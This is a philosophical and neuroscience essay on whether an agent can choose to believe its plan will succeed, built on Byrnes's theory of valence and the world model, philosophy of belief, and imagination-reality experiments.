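# Wishful thinking and the limits of willed belief: why an agent cannot simply choose to expect its plan to succeed

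## What is it to expect a plan to succeed?

Wishful thinking is believing something more strongly than the evidence warrants because one wants it to be true. People often do this without meaning to, but hardly anyone can do it by deciding to. Philosophers have long argued over doxastic voluntarism, the view that a person can believe something at will. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, approaches the question through a theory of how brains learn and plan. He argues that an agent has considerable choice over what it does and what it attends to, but cannot choose its beliefs in the same way. A person at a desk, for example, cannot decide to believe that they are scuba diving. By the same argument, an agent whose own model of the world predicts failure cannot simply decide to expect its plan to succeed.

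Whether an agent can choose to expect its plan to succeed depends a good deal on what "expect" means, and ordinary English uses the word loosely. Suppose a writer has a book due on 1 March and has met 2 of her last 10 deadlines. Her record puts her chance of meeting this one at about 20%. Because ten deadlines is a small sample, she might instead use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count and gives 3 in 12, or 25%. Facts about this particular book might move the figure further, but no sensible reading of her record would put it at 90%.

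### Five attitudes to one deadline

The writer wants to finish, and she could want it just as badly if her chance were 1%, because wanting doesn't depend on evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses "direction of fit" to explain how belief differs from desire: a belief ought to match the world, so believing something false is a mistake in a way that desiring something that isn't so is not.

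She may also hope to finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) sets out the standard account, on which hope consists of a desire for an outcome and a belief that it is possible. Many philosophers think hope also requires some further emotional engagement with the outcome. Either way, a person can hope for something very unlikely. People hope for miraculous cures that they do not expect, and the writer can hope to finish while correctly judging her chance to be 20%. An optimist thinks the outcome is more likely than not, or at least more likely than the evidence leads other people to think, and at 20% the writer is not an optimist.

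Imagining is freer still. She can picture the finished manuscript, the editor's reply and the first evening off in months without committing herself to any view about 1 March, and she may enjoy it very much. Plato discusses pleasures of anticipation in the *Philebus*. On Dorothea Frede's reading, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hope, a person in such cases is at present enjoying only a thought. So she can have some of the pleasure of success in advance, whatever the odds.

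The fourth attitude is acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for the purposes of acting or reasoning, whether or not one believes it. Suppose the publisher needs a date for the copy-editor. The writer says 2 March, blocks out that week for queries, and arranges her winter as though the book will be ready. Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. So she might accept the date when drawing up a schedule but not when deciding whether to borrow money against the payment due on delivery. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and from pretence because it actually guides what she does.

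A person can also believe something without accepting it. In another of Bratman's examples, someone about to climb a ladder believes that it is stable but, because a fall would be so bad, does not accept that it is until they have checked. The distinction also matters for juries. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), asks whether a verdict should declare what jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror can vote to acquit for lack of proof while still believing that the defendant did it.

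The writer's sincere expectation of success is the probability she actually gives to finishing by 1 March, as opposed to what she announces, hopes or pictures. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief*, cognitive psychologists tend to speak of "expectations" or "credences" rather than "beliefs", probably in part because "I believe that…" often signals a strong, faith-like conviction in everyday speech. Someone who says "I believe I'll make it" may well be declaring her resolve.

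Belief comes in degrees, which we can express as probabilities, where 0 is certainty that a claim is false, 1 is certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means thinking it as likely true as false. A high probability may not be enough for yes-or-no belief. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may give losing a probability of 0.9999 and still decline to say they believe they will lose, while flatly believing on weaker grounds that their son is at school. Philosophers disagree about how yes-or-no belief relates to degrees of belief. For a plan, the degree matters more, because the writer can think wishfully by raising her probability of finishing from 20% to 45% without ever being willing to say she believes she will finish.

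### How a sincere expectation shows

If what people announce is poor evidence of their degree of belief, we need another way to measure it. One standard approach equates a degree of belief with the highest price a person would pay for a bet that returns one unit if the claim is true. If the writer is 20% sure that she will deliver by 1 March, a ticket that pays $100 if she does is worth $20 to her. If she says she is 90% sure but won't pay $50 for the ticket, either she dislikes gambling or she is not 90% sure. To get around a dislike of gambling, we can instead let her choose between that ticket and one that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn in which half the balls are red. If she prefers the urn ticket, she puts her chance of delivering on time below 50%.

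Bets on oneself can mislead, though. A prize for delivering gives her another reason to work, so the bet may alter the chance it should measure, and she may back herself out of pride. This is one reason to look also at what she prepares for. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Belief in Belief*, illustrates this with Carl Sagan's parable of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. They propose to listen for its breathing, then to test the air for carbon dioxide, then to throw flour over it, and each time he has an excuse ready. Yudkowsky argues that the man must have an accurate picture of an ordinary, empty garage somewhere in his mind, because he knows in advance which results he will have to excuse.

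The writer is in a similar state if she tells her friends that the book is as good as done, but turns down a party to celebrate it on 3 March and has already drafted an apology to her editor. Yudkowsky distinguishes believing something from wanting to believe it and from believing that one believes it. The writer need not be lying to her friends, because she may sincerely believe that she believes the book will be ready, even while she prepares for it not to be.

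Fallbacks need careful interpretation, however, because confident people insure themselves too. Suppose she can pay $200 now for the right to move her slot at the printer, and that a late book would otherwise cost her $2,000. The payment makes sense whenever her chance of being late exceeds 10%, so we can infer only that she puts success below 90%. A writer who put it at 85% would also pay. If the right cost $1,200, paying would make sense only if she put lateness above 60%, so an expensive fallback is much stronger evidence of what she expects than a cheap one.

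The last sign that someone expects a plan to succeed is surprise when it fails, and this sign is the hardest to fake to oneself. If 1 March arrives with two chapters missing, a writer who expected to finish is surprised, while one who merely hoped to finish is disappointed instead and may notice that she knew all along she would not. A single outcome shows little when the probability is 20%, since events with that probability happen fairly often, but a person who repeatedly misses deadlines without being surprised probably did not expect to meet them.

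None of these signs is perfect. Dispositionalist philosophers hold that to believe something is just to be disposed to act, infer and be surprised in the right ways. Others think these dispositions are effects of an inner representation, and that illness or fear can stop it from showing in behaviour. The signs are useful on both views.

### Where the expectation comes from

The writer's 20% estimate comes from her world model, the internal model of how things are and what will happen next that she uses to perceive and to plan. In Byrnes's account, the brain trains this model by predicting incoming sensory input, comparing the prediction with what arrives, and using the mismatch, or prediction error, to correct the model. In his example, someone who opens a wallet hoping for a wad of cash and finds none comes to believe that it has no cash in it, however unwelcome the fact. Reward trains a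 different part of the system, which selects thoughts and actions.

The writer can't check whether she will meet a deadline two months away as she could check the inside of a wallet, but she can check many things that bear on it. If she predicts 1,000 words for the day and produces 400, she lowers her estimate of her pace, and finishing by 1 March then seems less likely. Some philosophers compare a person's beliefs to a map because of such connections, since moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast. If beliefs work this way, she cannot raise her expectation for the book without changing other beliefs. She would also need to expect faster days, fewer interruptions, or a shorter book. But people can hold inconsistent beliefs, which is a known difficulty for the map comparison, so these connections only discourage an isolated change without ruling it out.

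Control over a belief can be direct or indirect. Direct control, or "believing at will," would mean acquiring a belief by deciding to have it, whatever the evidence. Indirect control means changing one's beliefs by doing something else first. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a set of notes for a Harvard philosophy course, compares this with blushing. A person can make herself blush by deliberately walking into an embarrassing situation, but this does not show that she can blush at will. Nearly everyone agrees that people have some indirect control over their beliefs. Pascal advised people who wanted faith to go to mass and keep company with believers, and philosophers often imagine pills that would produce a belief faster.

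The two differ in whether the decision itself produces the belief or only sets up conditions under which the belief may form. Speed does not distinguish them. According to the notes, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi observed that cooking dinner takes many steps and is still fully voluntary.

The writer can raise her expectation indirectly in several ways. She can work harder, which raises her expectation by raising her actual chance, much as a person can come to believe that the lights are on by switching them on. She can also bias her evidence without changing her chance. Byrnes describes how he might come to sincerely believe that socialists tend to be violent by searching for news stories about violent socialists, reading the top fifty, and avoiding thinking too hard about what he is doing. His world model then learns from those stories. The writer could similarly reread her good reviews,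 phone the one friend who always delivers, and avoid the folder of old contracts.

Byrnes qualifies the claim about direct control. He denies that he could will the belief into existence with no evidence, but grants that people can will themselves into beliefs on very sketchy evidence. The writer has some evidence of this kind, if only the thought that this book feels different.

### Wishful thinking, motivated reasoning and self-deception

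People often use these three overlapping terms interchangeably, but they mean different things. Wishful thinking, as defined above, concerns a belief and its cause. If the writer signs the contract and puts her chance of delivering on time at 60% only because she feels enthusiastic, she is thinking wishfully. This is true even if she does deliver on time, because 60% was more than she had grounds for.

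Motivated reasoning is the activity of searching for, weighing or interpreting evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants. She might go through her 8 missed deadlines looking for reasons not to count them. Perhaps she was ill for two, an editor changed the brief on three more, and one fell in the month she moved house. Without those 6, her record becomes 2 out of 4, or 50%. Each excuse may be fair by itself, but she is biased because she never asks whether she met the other 2 deadlines through luck. If this reasoning fails to convince her, she has engaged in motivated reasoning without forming a wishful belief. Motivated reasoning can also favour failure. Byrnes points out that people sometimes want to fail, like a small child making a show of being unable to pick up a bowl. A writer who secretly wants to be rid of her contract may likewise persuade herself that she will miss a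 deadline she could meet.

Self-deception is coming to hold or keep a false belief through one's own motivated handling of evidence. Neil Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who sees signs that her business will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and even takes out a loan. At some level she is aware of the information that would correct her. The writer's forecast, "I will finish by 1 March", does not clearly fit this definition, because in January it is not yet known to be false. The writer's belief that she generally delivers on time, which would support the forecast, is a better candidate. Her record already contradicts that belief, and if she protects it by never opening the folder of contracts, she fits the definition well.

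Philosophers disagree about where wishful thinking ends and self-deception begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out the main positions. Intentionalists hold that self-deceivers mean to deceive themselves and wishful thinkers do not. Their opponents reject the appeal to intention and hold instead that self-deceivers recognise evidence against their belief, or at least have more of it than wishful thinkers do. The second approach seems safer here because it leaves open whether anyone can carry out an intention to deceive themselves, which is close to the question at issue.

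### The puzzle

Confidence is pleasant, and a writer who expects to finish may sleep better, dread her desk less and perhaps write faster. A high expectation can therefore benefit her whether or not it is accurate. She drinks coffee or takes a walk because it helps her work. She can daydream about 1 March whenever she likes, and she can accept the date for scheduling just because her publisher asks. If she could choose her expectation too, she would have a reason to set it high this afternoon and return it to 20% only when someone offered her a bet.

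A writer who wants to be confident in her plan cannot simply choose to expect it to succeed. A creature with this power would fare badly, since it could spend all day opening an empty wallet, expecting money every time. This explains why the limit is useful, but not how it works. The writer has a use for the confidence, and she can move her hands and her attention for much smaller benefits. We still need to explain why she cannot adopt the expectation in the same way.

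## Why can't a person at a desk believe they are scuba diving?

Byrnes answers this question with a theory of where thoughts come from. *Practically-A-Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten post about his later work, describes him as a physicist, AI researcher and amateur neuroscientist. He presents the theory as what he currently believes, without claiming that neuroscientists agree on it, and has revised his description of it several times. Some of the anatomy may well turn out to be wrong, but the argument about belief depends mostly on one claim from the theory, that brains learn how things are in a different way from how they learn what to do.

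### Constraints and choices

Byrnes proposes that a part of the brain he calls the Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, settles on one thought at a time. He uses "thought" broadly, for whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, so a thought can include what someone sees, remembers and intends. A large set of predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, then estimates what will follow from the thought. If the thought is "I'm going to eat candy right now", one of them predicts a sweet taste. Mostly innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with other information, such as pain and hunger, to assess whether the thought is good or bad. Byrnes calls this assessment valence. A thought with high valence stays, and can move muscles and bring up further thoughts. The brain discards a thought with very low valence, and the Thought Generator produces another.

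Within this loop, a person at a desk can freely do many things, such as make a plan, whistle a tune, recall a holiday or stand up. Byrnes calls these options choices, and he thinks reinforcement learning (learning from reward) determines which of them a person takes. But the Thought Generator can only produce thoughts that fit the current sensory input, past input and everything else in the world model. Byrnes calls these limits constraints, and valence selects among the thoughts that satisfy them. Sincerely believing that one is diving might be delightful, but the Thought Generator of someone at a desk can't produce that belief, so valence can't select it.

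Byrnes gives three examples. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston generally can't think that they are scuba diving off the coast of Madagascar. Byrnes can't think that he is looking at a cat on his desk, because there is no cat. He also can't think of a static spinning spherical octagon.

The octagon differs from the other two examples because the idea contradicts itself. A static thing doesn't spin, so no evidence could ever support the idea, and Byrnes reports that he can't even imagine it. Diving off Madagascar is ruled out only by evidence, which a plane ticket and a boat would change, and anyone can imagine the dive or the cat. A plan that will probably fail isn't self-contradictory either, so the dive and the cat are better guides to what an agent can expect of its plans. The octagon may also overstate the limits on imagination. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper on how mental images interfere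 with perception, cites Sartre for the claim that people can often imagine impossible objects vividly, though he may have meant a milder sort of impossibility.

Constraints can also keep an unwelcome thought in place. When someone's arm itches badly, thoughts about the itch are unpleasant, and the brain keeps discarding them. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes suggests that the itch signal restricts which thoughts can replace them, so the next thought is about the itch too. If low valence can't remove a true belief about an itchy arm, it is less surprising that high valence can't make a person at a desk believe they are scuba diving in the Indian Ocean.

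Briefly ignoring the desk probably wouldn't let the person believe they are scuba diving. When a reader asked Byrnes about things that people see without attending to them, such as the black border around a laptop screen, he replied that a small part of the cortex still represents the border, and that activity elsewhere in the cortex has to be compatible with it. If so, even when a person is absorbed in a daydream about the sea, the pressure of the chair and the dryness of their clothes still count against the belief that they are in it. Over a longer period, people can influence their beliefs by choosing what to attend to, which will matter for self-deception.

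### Why reward does not teach the model

All this depends on the world model being accurate enough to exclude pleasant falsehoods. Byrnes thinks it is, because prediction error corrects it and reward does not. We can write the simplest version of such a correction as a formula:

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (what arrived − old expectation)

Suppose the owner of the empty wallet expects to find $500 and corrects his expectation by half of the error each time he opens it. He expects $250 at the second opening, $125 at the third, and about $16 after five disappointments. A real person would learn faster. The formula doesn't include how much he enjoys money, so a poorer man who wanted the $500 ten times as much would lower his expectation to $16 just as quickly.

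Suppose the brain instead strengthened whichever expectation felt best. Expecting $500 feels better than expecting nothing, so opening the wallet would strengthen that expectation each time, whatever the wallet held. Byrnes made the same point about perception in a 2021 blog post. If the brain rewarded itself for looking at beautiful ocean scenes, and that reward trained its visual system, the system would learn to interpret everything as a beautiful ocean scene. An office worker with such a brain might well believe she was by the sea.

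He also had a more technical reason for favouring prediction. A reward is a single number, so a learner that gets a low one finds out only that something went wrong, like a student who gets a bad mark on an essay. A failed prediction also shows where it went wrong and in which direction, like a teacher's comment explaining what to change. A visual system has a great many details to get right, so it would learn slowly from rewards alone.

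Byrnes has since added a notice at the top of the 2021 post warning readers not to assume that he still endorses everything in it. He has also narrowed its main claim to say that reward isn't *directly* involved in *low-level* sensory processing, and he makes an exception for the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area that helps people recognise objects.

The post also discusses some awkward evidence. Stănişor and colleagues (2013) had macaques look at dots whose colour determined how much reward they got, and found that the size of the reward affected activity in the primary visual cortex, which does low-level processing. Byrnes suspects that the monkeys paid closer attention to the dots that were worth more. He points out that the effect of reward appeared after about the same delay as the effects of attention. This explanation is plausible but tentative, since he calls his own review of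 these studies quick and dirty.

Another objection, from a commenter on the post, was that people learn to see in ways that are useful to them. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can often tell that a premature baby is developing a dangerous infection before the tests show it. When the researcher Beth Crandall interviewed such nurses about particular cases, almost half of the signs they had been using were new to the medical literature. The usefulness of spotting infections had presumably shaped their vision. Byrnes replied that reward affects vision indirectly. It directs the nurse's eyes and attention to places likely to hold valuable information, and her visual system then learns, still by prediction, to recognise the patterns there. This distinction seems right, because the nurse's training makes her better at seeing that a baby is ill even though she wants it to be well.

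Byrnes extends the point to the part of the brain that estimates how rewarding a thought or situation will be. This part also learns to make its estimates accurate rather than to maximize them. If it learned to maximize them, every prospect would come to look wonderful.

### Four seconds of evidence

People can easily underestimate how strongly ordinary sensations count against the belief that they are diving. Bayes' rule lets us calculate this. To update the odds on a claim, we multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

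Suppose that what the person senses each second is 1,000 times as probable if they are at a desk as if they are diving. This number is made up, and probably too small. Suppose also that they start out convinced they are diving, at odds of a million to one in favour. After one second the odds are down to 1,000 to 1, and after two they are even. After three seconds they are 1,000 to 1 against diving, and after four they are a million to one against. The odds in favour of diving after *n* seconds are 1,000,000 × (1/1,000)ⁿ.

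Even if a person at a desk could use willpower to raise the odds they assign to scuba diving a thousandfold, the next second of sensation would cancel the increase, and they would have to repeat the effort every second to keep the belief.

The calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats each second as independent. Someone who suspects a trick with a virtual-reality headset would learn a lot from the first second of seeing the desk and less from the next, since the headset would produce both. Suppose that every second after the first favours the desk by only 10 to 1. The belief would last slightly longer, but the odds would still be even after four seconds and a million to one against diving after ten.

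Closing one's eyes doesn't help much either. It blocks most new visual evidence, but without new evidence the odds that the person is scuba diving stay where they were, which is very low. The person remembers sitting down ten minutes ago and doesn't remember flying to Madagascar. Memory and general knowledge therefore count against the belief even when the senses contribute little. Nobody can yet see a plan's outcome, so the same limit can apply to plans only if memory and general knowledge work this way.

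### Imagining the sea

A person at a desk can easily imagine a dive in detail without believing they are diving. This is puzzling because the brain seems to use much of the same machinery for imagining as for perceiving.

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* why the brain would use its perceptual system to imagine. Someone who wonders whether a couch will fit through the front door can picture turning it. This only helps if the imagined couch behaves like a real one, so imagination has to draw on what the brain has learned about moving objects. Keeping a complete second copy of that knowledge just for imagining would be very wasteful. Copying only the picture of the couch wouldn't work, because a picture doesn't contain the knowledge of what happens next. The efficient solution is to imagine with the perceptual system itself, and there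 is good evidence that people do. Researchers recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains (Caltech, *Imagine That*), and found that imagining an object reactivated some of the same neurons as seeing it (Science News, *Seeing and imagining activate some of the same brain cells*).

But then the brain needs some way to tell whether it is perceiving or imagining. Perhaps it keeps track of its intentions. If I set out to picture a fish, my brain can discount any fish that then appears. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this idea against a simpler one, that the brain adds the imagined and perceived signals together and treats the total as real if it is strong enough.

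In one experiment, 272 people imagined a striped pattern while looking at moving visual noise. On the last trial, without telling them, the researchers faded in a real pattern until it was just about detectable, then asked whether there had been a real pattern or only an imagined one. Each person did this only once, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them. The probability of judging the pattern real was 0.41 when it matched the imagined one and 0.25 when its stripes ran at right angles to it. If the brain discounted what it had intended to imagine, people should have missed the matching pattern more often. In a second experiment, 339 people were shown no real pattern, and those who wrongly thought they had seen one rated their imagery as more vivid (2.8 on average, against 2.29 for the rest).

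In *Mistaking imagination for reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) had already found in three experiments that imagining a pattern made people more likely to report seeing it. The obvious alternative explanation, that imagining a pattern makes people expect to see it, did not account for the effect.

Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, used brain scans to look for the mechanism. As Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes the experiment, participants watched a screen of static while imagining stripes that sloped left or right. Half the time the screen also contained faint real stripes, which did not always match the imagined ones, and participants had to say whether real stripes were present. Again, people who were imagining the pattern they were looking for were more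 likely to report it, even when the screen showed only static. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples, predicted whether they would judge the stripes to be real, including when they had only imagined them. The researchers think that this activity reflects the sum of what people see and what they imagine, and that another region, the anterior insula, compares it with a threshold. Imagery normally falls short of the threshold because it lacks input from the eyes.

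These results are correlations. Nobody has yet shown that stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more real, though Dijkstra told Scientific American that her group plans to try. In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, a commentary on the single-neuron recordings, Fleming and Dijkstra say it is still unknown how the brain distinguishes activity caused by perception from activity caused by imagination.

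Whether an experience seems real depends on more than signal strength. Hume thought that people experience vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary, but his critic Thomas Reid found it nonsensical that belief and imagination should differ only in degree. *Imagery* sides partly with Reid, on the grounds that plausibility and control also matter, since people can summon and move mental images by thought but not physical objects. Dijkstra similarly argues that however vividly someone imagines a pink elephant, they probably won't think it is real, because they know that pink elephants don't exist.

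The experiments mostly fit Byrnes's view that a single model does both the perceiving and the imagining, and that sensory input makes most of the difference between them. But they also suggest that the constraint is a matter of degree. People usually avoid mistaking what they imagine for reality because the image is weak and the evidence against it is strong, not because they intended to imagine it. The experiments deliberately used poor evidence. If each second of looking at static favours "no stripes" by only 1.1 to 1, ten seconds amount to about 2.6 to 1, and a vivid image can outweigh that. At a desk, a single second might favour "not scuba diving" by 1,000 to 1, which a vivid image can't outweigh. Some participants did form a false belief, but as a side effect of deciding to imagine stripes, not by choosing to believe.

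### What happens in dreams

If sensory input is what prevents the person at the desk from believing they are diving, the belief should become possible when that input fades. Something close to this happens in REM sleep, when people have many of their most vivid dreams and the brain responds less to the senses. Researchers have pumped the smell of peppermint into sleepers' noses to try to get it into their dreams, without success. They have also taped sleepers' eyes open and shown them objects such as a coffeepot, but hardly anyone dreamed about the objects. While dreaming, a person asleep in Boston can be certain that they are swimming off Madagascar.

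We would expect roughly this from the arithmetic. If sleep lowers the likelihood ratio for each second from 1,000 to 1 to nearly 1 to 1, sensation hardly moves the odds, and the dreamer goes on believing whatever the brain's own activity suggests. This also fits Antti Revonsuo's 1995 proposal, set out in *Consciousness as reality-modeling and world-simulation*, that waking experience and dreams are both models of a world with a self at the centre and differ in what influences the model. *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* uses comparable artificial neural networks, which alternate between a "wake" phase, in which they process sensory input, and a "sleep" phase, in which they generate similar activity by themselves. The researchers simulate a psychedelic drug by shifting a network part of the way towards sleep. If their hypothesis is correct, the drug's effect would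 be an intermediate case, in which a person is awake with their eyes open but the senses influence the model less.

Dreams are not a clean experiment, though, because sleep changes much more than sensory input. Dreamers seldom remember going to bed or ask how they got to Madagascar, so their memory and general knowledge aren't working normally either. In lucid dreams, some of that knowledge returns. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) note in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* that a lucid dreamer's experience feels real even though the dreamer knows it isn't. Sensory input is presumably still reduced and the sea still looks wet, but the dreamer no longer believes in it. Some philosophers would add that even ordinary dreamers don't believe their dreams and are only absorbed in imagining them. If they are right, dreams don't show that belief can be independent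 of the senses.

Suppose they are wrong and dreamers do believe their dreams. Even then, dreamers don't usually choose what to believe. Most people can't decide at bedtime what they will dream, so weakening the constraints on belief doesn't by itself put belief under voluntary control. Nightmares are harder for Byrnes to explain. If the brain discards unpleasant thoughts and very little constrains what replaces them, dreams should be pleasant. He could reply that fear restricts a dreamer's thoughts much as an itch restricts the thoughts of someone awake. He already explains in this way why a parent whose child has missed a curfew pictures one disaster after another without wanting any of them. But it is unclear whether this explanation works for nightmares.

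Waking from a dream of scuba diving is the more straightforward evidence. The sleeper feels the pillow, sees the light from the window, and within moments stops believing they are in the sea, however much they were enjoying the dream.

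## Does the same limit hold for expecting a plan to succeed?

A person at a desk gets evidence every second that they are not underwater, but a writer in January gets no such evidence about what will happen on 1 March. If she can't choose to expect to finish her book by then, something other than her present sensations must prevent her.

In his main accounts of belief and planning, Byrnes does not compare expecting a plan to work with believing that one is scuba diving. He even counts making a plan as a free choice. But he also makes separate remarks about planning, prediction and reward, and we can combine them into an argument:

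1. To judge whether a plan will work, an agent uses its world model, the same one that it uses to perceive.
2. The agent's sincere expectation of success is what this model predicts will happen if the agent carries out the plan.
3. Neither wanting nor deciding directly changes what the model predicts.

Conclusion: when an agent's world model predicts that a plan will fail, the agent can't come to expect success simply by deciding to.

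The conclusion follows from the premises, and it leaves the agent free to make any plan. The writer can plan to write 3,000 words a day until March, and even start, without expecting to keep it up. It is less clear whether the premises are true. The argument depends most on the third, which is also the hardest to extend from perception to plans.

### Opening a coconut

Byrnes illustrates planning with a coconut that he wants to eat but doesn't know how to open. He keeps the ending he wants, an open coconut, fixed in his mind and searches for a beginning that would lead to it. He might think of squeezing the coconut, then dropping it on the carpet, then hitting it with a hammer. The search ends when he finds a beginning that makes the whole story plausible, meaning compatible with his world model. He can then try the plan, expecting that it might work.

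Desire determines which ending he searches for. It also keeps him searching, because an open coconut is a pleasant thought and some of the pleasure spreads to his other thoughts during the search. His world model separately rules out beginnings that wouldn't lead to that ending. If desire could also determine which beginnings he expects to work, the search would stop at his first idea. For example, he could stare at the coconut, expect it to open, and never fetch the hammer.

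This supports the first premise, as does the earlier point that people imagine turning a couch with the same machinery they use to see one. Byrnes also mentions recordings from rats at a fork in a maze. Activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, suggests that the rats imagine one route and then the other. People don't always plan like this. Someone may order a birthday cake because it is customary, without predicting much. But a person who acts from habit isn't trying to expect success either, so such cases don't count against the argument.

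A more serious difficulty is that a plausible plan may still be improbable. A forum post called *Backchaining causes wishful thinking* argues that searching backwards from a wanted ending can produce wishful thinking. People are used to stringing actions together, and they accept a long string even when each step is only a little more likely than not to work. This is usually fine for actions, since they notice when a step fails and can try again, but it works badly for beliefs because people get no immediate sign that a new belief is false.

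Suppose a plan has five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of working on each attempt. If the planner can try each step up to three times, each has a 94% chance of eventually working, and the whole plan has a 72% chance. With only one attempt at each step, the plan has an 8% chance. A planner who considers only whether each step is likely to work may therefore feel confident in a plan that has a 92% chance of failing.

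An agent can expect too much in this way without choosing what to expect. The planner's desire hasn't changed any of the five estimates. The planner has never multiplied them together, and would find it hard to keep expecting success after doing so.

### Daydreaming about cake

If the brain keeps thoughts that feel good, it isn't obvious why anyone gets beyond daydreaming. Byrnes illustrates this with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. He ate a slice two years ago and has wanted another ever since. He imagines a ladder of thoughts about it, from idle musing to a hypothetical plan to get some, then a decision to get some, and finally a forkful on its way to his mouth.

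Each thought on the ladder is in some sense more "real" than the one before. The most real thoughts often come just before actual cake, and the less real ones often come just before more real ones. The part of the brain that estimates valence learns this pattern early in life, so a plan to get cake feels better than musing about cake, and a decision to get it feels better still. Since the brain tends to keep thoughts with higher valence, Byrnes's thinking tends to move along the ladder until he eats.

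In an earlier version of this account, Byrnes suggested that a thought is more real when it more strongly activates the concept of eating the cake. Eli Tyre objected in a comment that vividly imagining a mouthful surely activates that concept more than opening a map to find a cash machine, in order to get cash, buy eggs and milk, and bake a cake. Yet the plan is much more likely to end in cake. The earlier account therefore seemed to imply that people would favour vivid fantasies and seldom plan anything.

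Byrnes replied that some signals in the cortex must distinguish viable plans from fantasies, because people can tell the two apart by introspection. He doesn't say what the signals are, but the brain can learn that they predict good outcomes, and so come to prefer plans. It doesn't learn that fantasy is worthless, because fantasies sometimes lead to plans and often provide some immediate pleasure. In January 2026 he rewrote the account so that it no longer depends on any particular view of what makes a thought real, and he called the previous version dubious.

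The reply answers Tyre's objection but raises another problem for the argument about expectation. If a viable plan feels better than a fantasy, a hopeless plan would also feel better if the brain mistook it for a viable one. We need a reason to think that a brain which favours pleasant thoughts won't treat all its pleasant plans as viable.

Learning is part of the reason. Suppose a slice of cake is worth 10 points and viable plans lead to cake 60% of the time. Thoughts the brain marks as viable plans are then worth 6 points on average. If one daydream in twenty turns into such a plan, a daydream is worth 0.3 points. Now suppose the brain starts marking every daydream as a viable plan, and there are nine daydreams for each real plan. Only about 9% of marked thoughts will then lead to cake. As the brain learns this, the value of the mark will drop from 6 points to about 0.9.

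But this correction works over many plans, so it can't stop the occasional hopeless plan from being pleasant and seeming viable. It will also be slow for things people do only a few times in their lives, like writing a book or starting a business. Byrnes's account therefore gives good reason to think people can generally tell a plan from a daydream, but less reason to think they can tell a good plan from a bad one.

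### Intellectual and visceral expectation

Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of expectation, which the second premise treats as one. Before his first bite of prinsesstårta, he expected intellectually that it would be very good, and would have sincerely said so if asked. But he didn't expect it viscerally, because his body had prepared only for a mildly nice cake. In his theory, the intellectual expectation belongs to the world model, and the visceral one belongs to the predictors that assess each thought and prepare the body for what is coming.

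When he took the bite, circuits in his brainstem responded to the taste and sent back a correction. The next time he lifted a forkful of that cake, the predictors prepared his body for something much better. Byrnes says people have no voluntary control over the predictors, which learn only from these after-the-fact corrections. He thinks this makes evolutionary sense, because an animal that could set its own predictors could feel rewarded without doing anything useful.

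The two kinds of expectation can conflict. Byrnes describes ordering a cake for next week while very nauseous. He knows he will have recovered by then and will be delighted to have the cake, but ordering it still feels disgusting. If he could choose his visceral expectations, he would have a good reason to change them now, and accurate information to base the change on. Instead he has to order the cake despite the disgust, perhaps by thinking of himself as a person with foresight.

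People have some indirect control over these reactions. Byrnes suggests that he could bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the cold rain. But doing so doesn't make him believe there are any kittens outside. He has chosen what to think about, and the predictors have responded to the thought as experience trained them to. Similarly, a writer who imagines handing in her manuscript may feel a rush of relief while her estimate of success stays at 20%.

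If her sincere expectation is the one that guides her bets and fallbacks, it is mostly the intellectual one. Byrnes thinks that visceral predictions such as salivation have little effect on long-term planning, although he is more confident of this for rodents than for people. For a deadline two months away, the second premise is therefore about right if it refers to intellectual expectation. The conclusion also holds for visceral expectation, because she can't choose that either. She may still be stuck with a combination she dislikes, such as a reasonable forecast and a feeling of dread.

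### Why reward matters more for plans than for vision

The case for the third premise has so far come from perception, where prediction error corrects the world model and reward does not. But reward does affect plans. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander imagines someone who travels to Lion Country and gets mauled by lions. The brain should then make plans like "go to Lion Country" less likely in future. Vision can't work this way, because the mauling would make lions harder to see. But expectations about plans might be more like plans than like vision, in which case reward might shape them too.

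A plan, however, involves both a tendency to do something and a prediction of what will happen if one does it. The mauled traveller becomes reluctant to go back to Lion Country and also expects to meet lions there. If the traveller then learns that their child is lost there, they want to go and set off at once, but they still expect lions, however much they wish the lions were gone. The higher stakes have changed their tendency to go but not their prediction, and the third premise is only about the prediction.

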